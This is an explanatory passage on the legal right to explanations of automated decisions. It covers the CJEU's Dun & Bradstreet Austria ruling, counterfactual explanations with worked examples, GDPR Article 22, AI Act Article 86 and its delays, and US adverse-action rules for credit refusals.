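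### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court reasoned that people need to know the reasons for such decisions to exercise their right to contest them effectively.

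The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet calculated one result for CK and another for the operator, it has to explain the difference. The Court also ruled that a company must explain a calculation even if it is complex, so a company that uses a neural network still has this duty.

A company cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A file of six million weights would therefore not be an adequate answer to a request, though a short formula could be. If Dun & Bradstreet had really added up a few factors with equal weights, it could have explained this in a sentence or two.

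A concise explanation is easier to understand than the expert's list but harder to check. The Court confirmed that CK could see her personal data and the credit profile the company produced from it, but did not order the company to give her everything on the list. If she suspects the new explanation is also wrong, she may again need an authority or a court to investigate.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that this blanket exclusion violates the GDPR. A company covered by the ruling therefore cannot do what Facebook did with its suicide alerts and decide for itself what to keep secret.

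The Court of Justice only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide the case. By the time it ruled, more than five years had passed since the 2019 decision in CK's favour. Such a delay makes an explanation almost useless to someone who needs a phone, though other applicants can now rely on the ruling.

### How different data would have changed the result

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, an approach Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to understand the model.

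As an invented example, suppose a phone company accepts applicants who score at least 55 and calculates the score as

score = 10 + 3 × years at current address + 0.02 × monthly income in euros

An applicant who has lived at her address for two years and earns €1,500 a month scores 10 + 6 + 30 = 46, nine points too few. Either three more years at the address or another €450 a month would add nine points, so the company could tell her that it would have accepted her with five years at her address or an income of €1,950 a month.

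For more complicated models, a program has to search for such changes. Wachter and colleagues look for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ the score needed, x the person's real data, and d the distance between the real and the altered data. The first part penalises missing the needed score, and the second penalises large changes. The program increases λ until the altered data give a score close enough to y′.

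To compare years with euros, the method divides each change by a measure of how much people typically differ in that characteristic. If people typically differ by four years in time at an address and by €500 in income, the change of address history has a distance of 3/4 = 0.75 and the change of income has a distance of 450/500 = 0.9, so the program would report the address history. If people typically differed by only three years, the first distance would be 1, and the program would report the income. Both explanations are true, but the applicant would learn about only one of her options. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

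A company can do this without publishing its model, though it reveals some of how the model works. In the example, the applicant can work out that a year at her address counts as much as €150 of monthly income.

A counterfactual can also be useful when nobody can act on it. If a company told a woman that it would have accepted a man with the same data, she could not use this as advice, but she would have strong grounds for a complaint. In CK's case, the company would have to calculate the counterfactual with the profiling it actually used, because the score it had disclosed already showed her as creditworthy, and a counterfactual based on that score would require no change to her data.

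### When the data are posts

Counterfactuals work less well for posts. Suppose an insurer gives a discount only if a driver's risk score is below 0.5, and converts a weighted sum z into this score with the same formula as the last layer of a neural network. Each of a driver's ten posts with exclamation marks adds 0.3 to z, and everything else contributes a total of −2.2.

| Change to the driver's posts | z | Risk score | Discount |
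|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.69 | No |
| Delete two of the ten posts | 0.2 | 0.55 | No |
| Delete three of the ten posts | −0.1 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Add three posts with lists, each contributing −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Replace the exclamation marks in all ten posts | −2.2 | 0.10 | Yes |

Deleting any three of the ten posts is enough, and there are 120 ways to choose them. If the insurer names only one set of three, the driver may wrongly think those posts were worse than the other seven.

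"Delete these posts" is also odd advice, because deleting posts does not make anyone a safer driver, whereas a higher income does make it easier to pay a phone bill. If many drivers followed the advice, the score would predict accidents less accurately. To get cheaper insurance, people might also start censoring what they write to friends.

The last row of the table is not the smallest change, but it is more informative because it shows what the ten posts have in common. It comes closer to explaining the principles applied, as the Court requires. There may be no such simple summary for a neural network's forecast, because the posts that change the result may share nothing that a person could name.

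Even so, a list of posts can help a driver contest the decision, just as it could have helped Predictim's sitters. To help her do that, the insurer should present the posts as the basis of its decision, not as things she should delete.

### Which forecasts the ruling covers

The right to this explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, meaning those that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and the operator refused the contract. The Court had dealt with this division of labour in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when making, performing or ending a contract, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten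 zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry.

If the systems that forecast from posts all operated in the EU, this test would probably give the following results.

| Forecast | Who acts on it | Covered by Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictim's rating of a sitter | A parent | Yes, if the parent relies heavily on the rating |
| Admiral's estimate of driving risk | Pricing software | Only if losing the discount is a significant effect |
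| Facebook's suicide alert | Reviewers | No, if they really assess each case themselves |
| Warning about a user of a youth forum | A moderator | No, on the same condition |
| EMBERS's protest forecast | Analysts | No, because it makes no decision about an individual |

Human review can therefore remove the right to an explanation, even if the score influences the reviewer. Merely approving every result does not count as review. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the reviewer must have the training and authority to depart from the result. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if someone genuinely examined the case, even if that person tended to follow the machine, and experiments on over-reliance show that this tendency is common. The SCHUFA judgment helps the affected person if the score largely determines the result, but that person may find it hard to prove how much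 a reviewer relied on the score.

People whose cases fall outside Article 22 can still ask for their personal data, including data a company has generated about them. A European sitter could learn this way that she had scored a 2 for disrespect, but she might not learn why.

Article 22 also restricts decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Companies generally need safeguards and either explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest to use such data. This restriction matters for social-media data because people often mention their illnesses or beliefs in posts.

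### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based mainly on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it matters most for decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

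The high-risk systems include those for credit scoring and for evaluating job applicants. The only insurance systems included are those that assess risks and set prices for health and life policies, so Admiral's car insurance would not be covered. Software like Predictim's might count as evaluating job applicants. If it does, the duty to explain falls on whoever uses it to make the decision, but the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so a childcare agency would have to explain a rejection and a parent probably would not.

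It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 by delaying the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III. It did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article appears to have applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

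Two arguments count against this reading. First, Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Second, the AI Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts existing systems from Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

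In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warned that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. A company that wants to avoid explaining its decisions therefore has a reason to launch its system early and not change the design afterwards.

Under the AI Act, adding a human reviewer does not keep a system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not people are involved in its use (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). The Commission expected to publish the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

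### Pending changes to the GDPR

The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). In mid-November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as planned, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

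The Paypers reports that the member states' position would also generally allow companies to process personal data for AI without consent, including social-media posts written years ago. It would also let companies treat some requests for data as excessive. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many similar requests solely to harm a company. An ordinary request from someone like CK would not meet that description, but a company might claim it did and so delay its answer.

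### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law imposes a narrower duty, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be the main factors the lender actually used, even if their relevance is not obvious. The regulation's official interpretations give the age of the applicant's car as an example.

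In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty also applies to black-box models. A lender may not use a model for a decision if the model is too complex for the lender to give accurate reasons. The bureau added that, because post hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender that copies the largest SHAP values into a refusal letter without testing them might therefore break the law.

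The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) summary of *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB generally no longer wanted to issue guidance but did not dispute the documents' conclusions. The CFPB has also archived *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which dealt with its sample forms for refusals. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and the NCLC (2025) advises lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

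Lenders must still name the factors, but Regulation B's official interpretations do not require them to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a lender refused someone mainly because of exclamation marks in their posts, it would have to say so, but would not have to explain why it associates them with unpaid debts.
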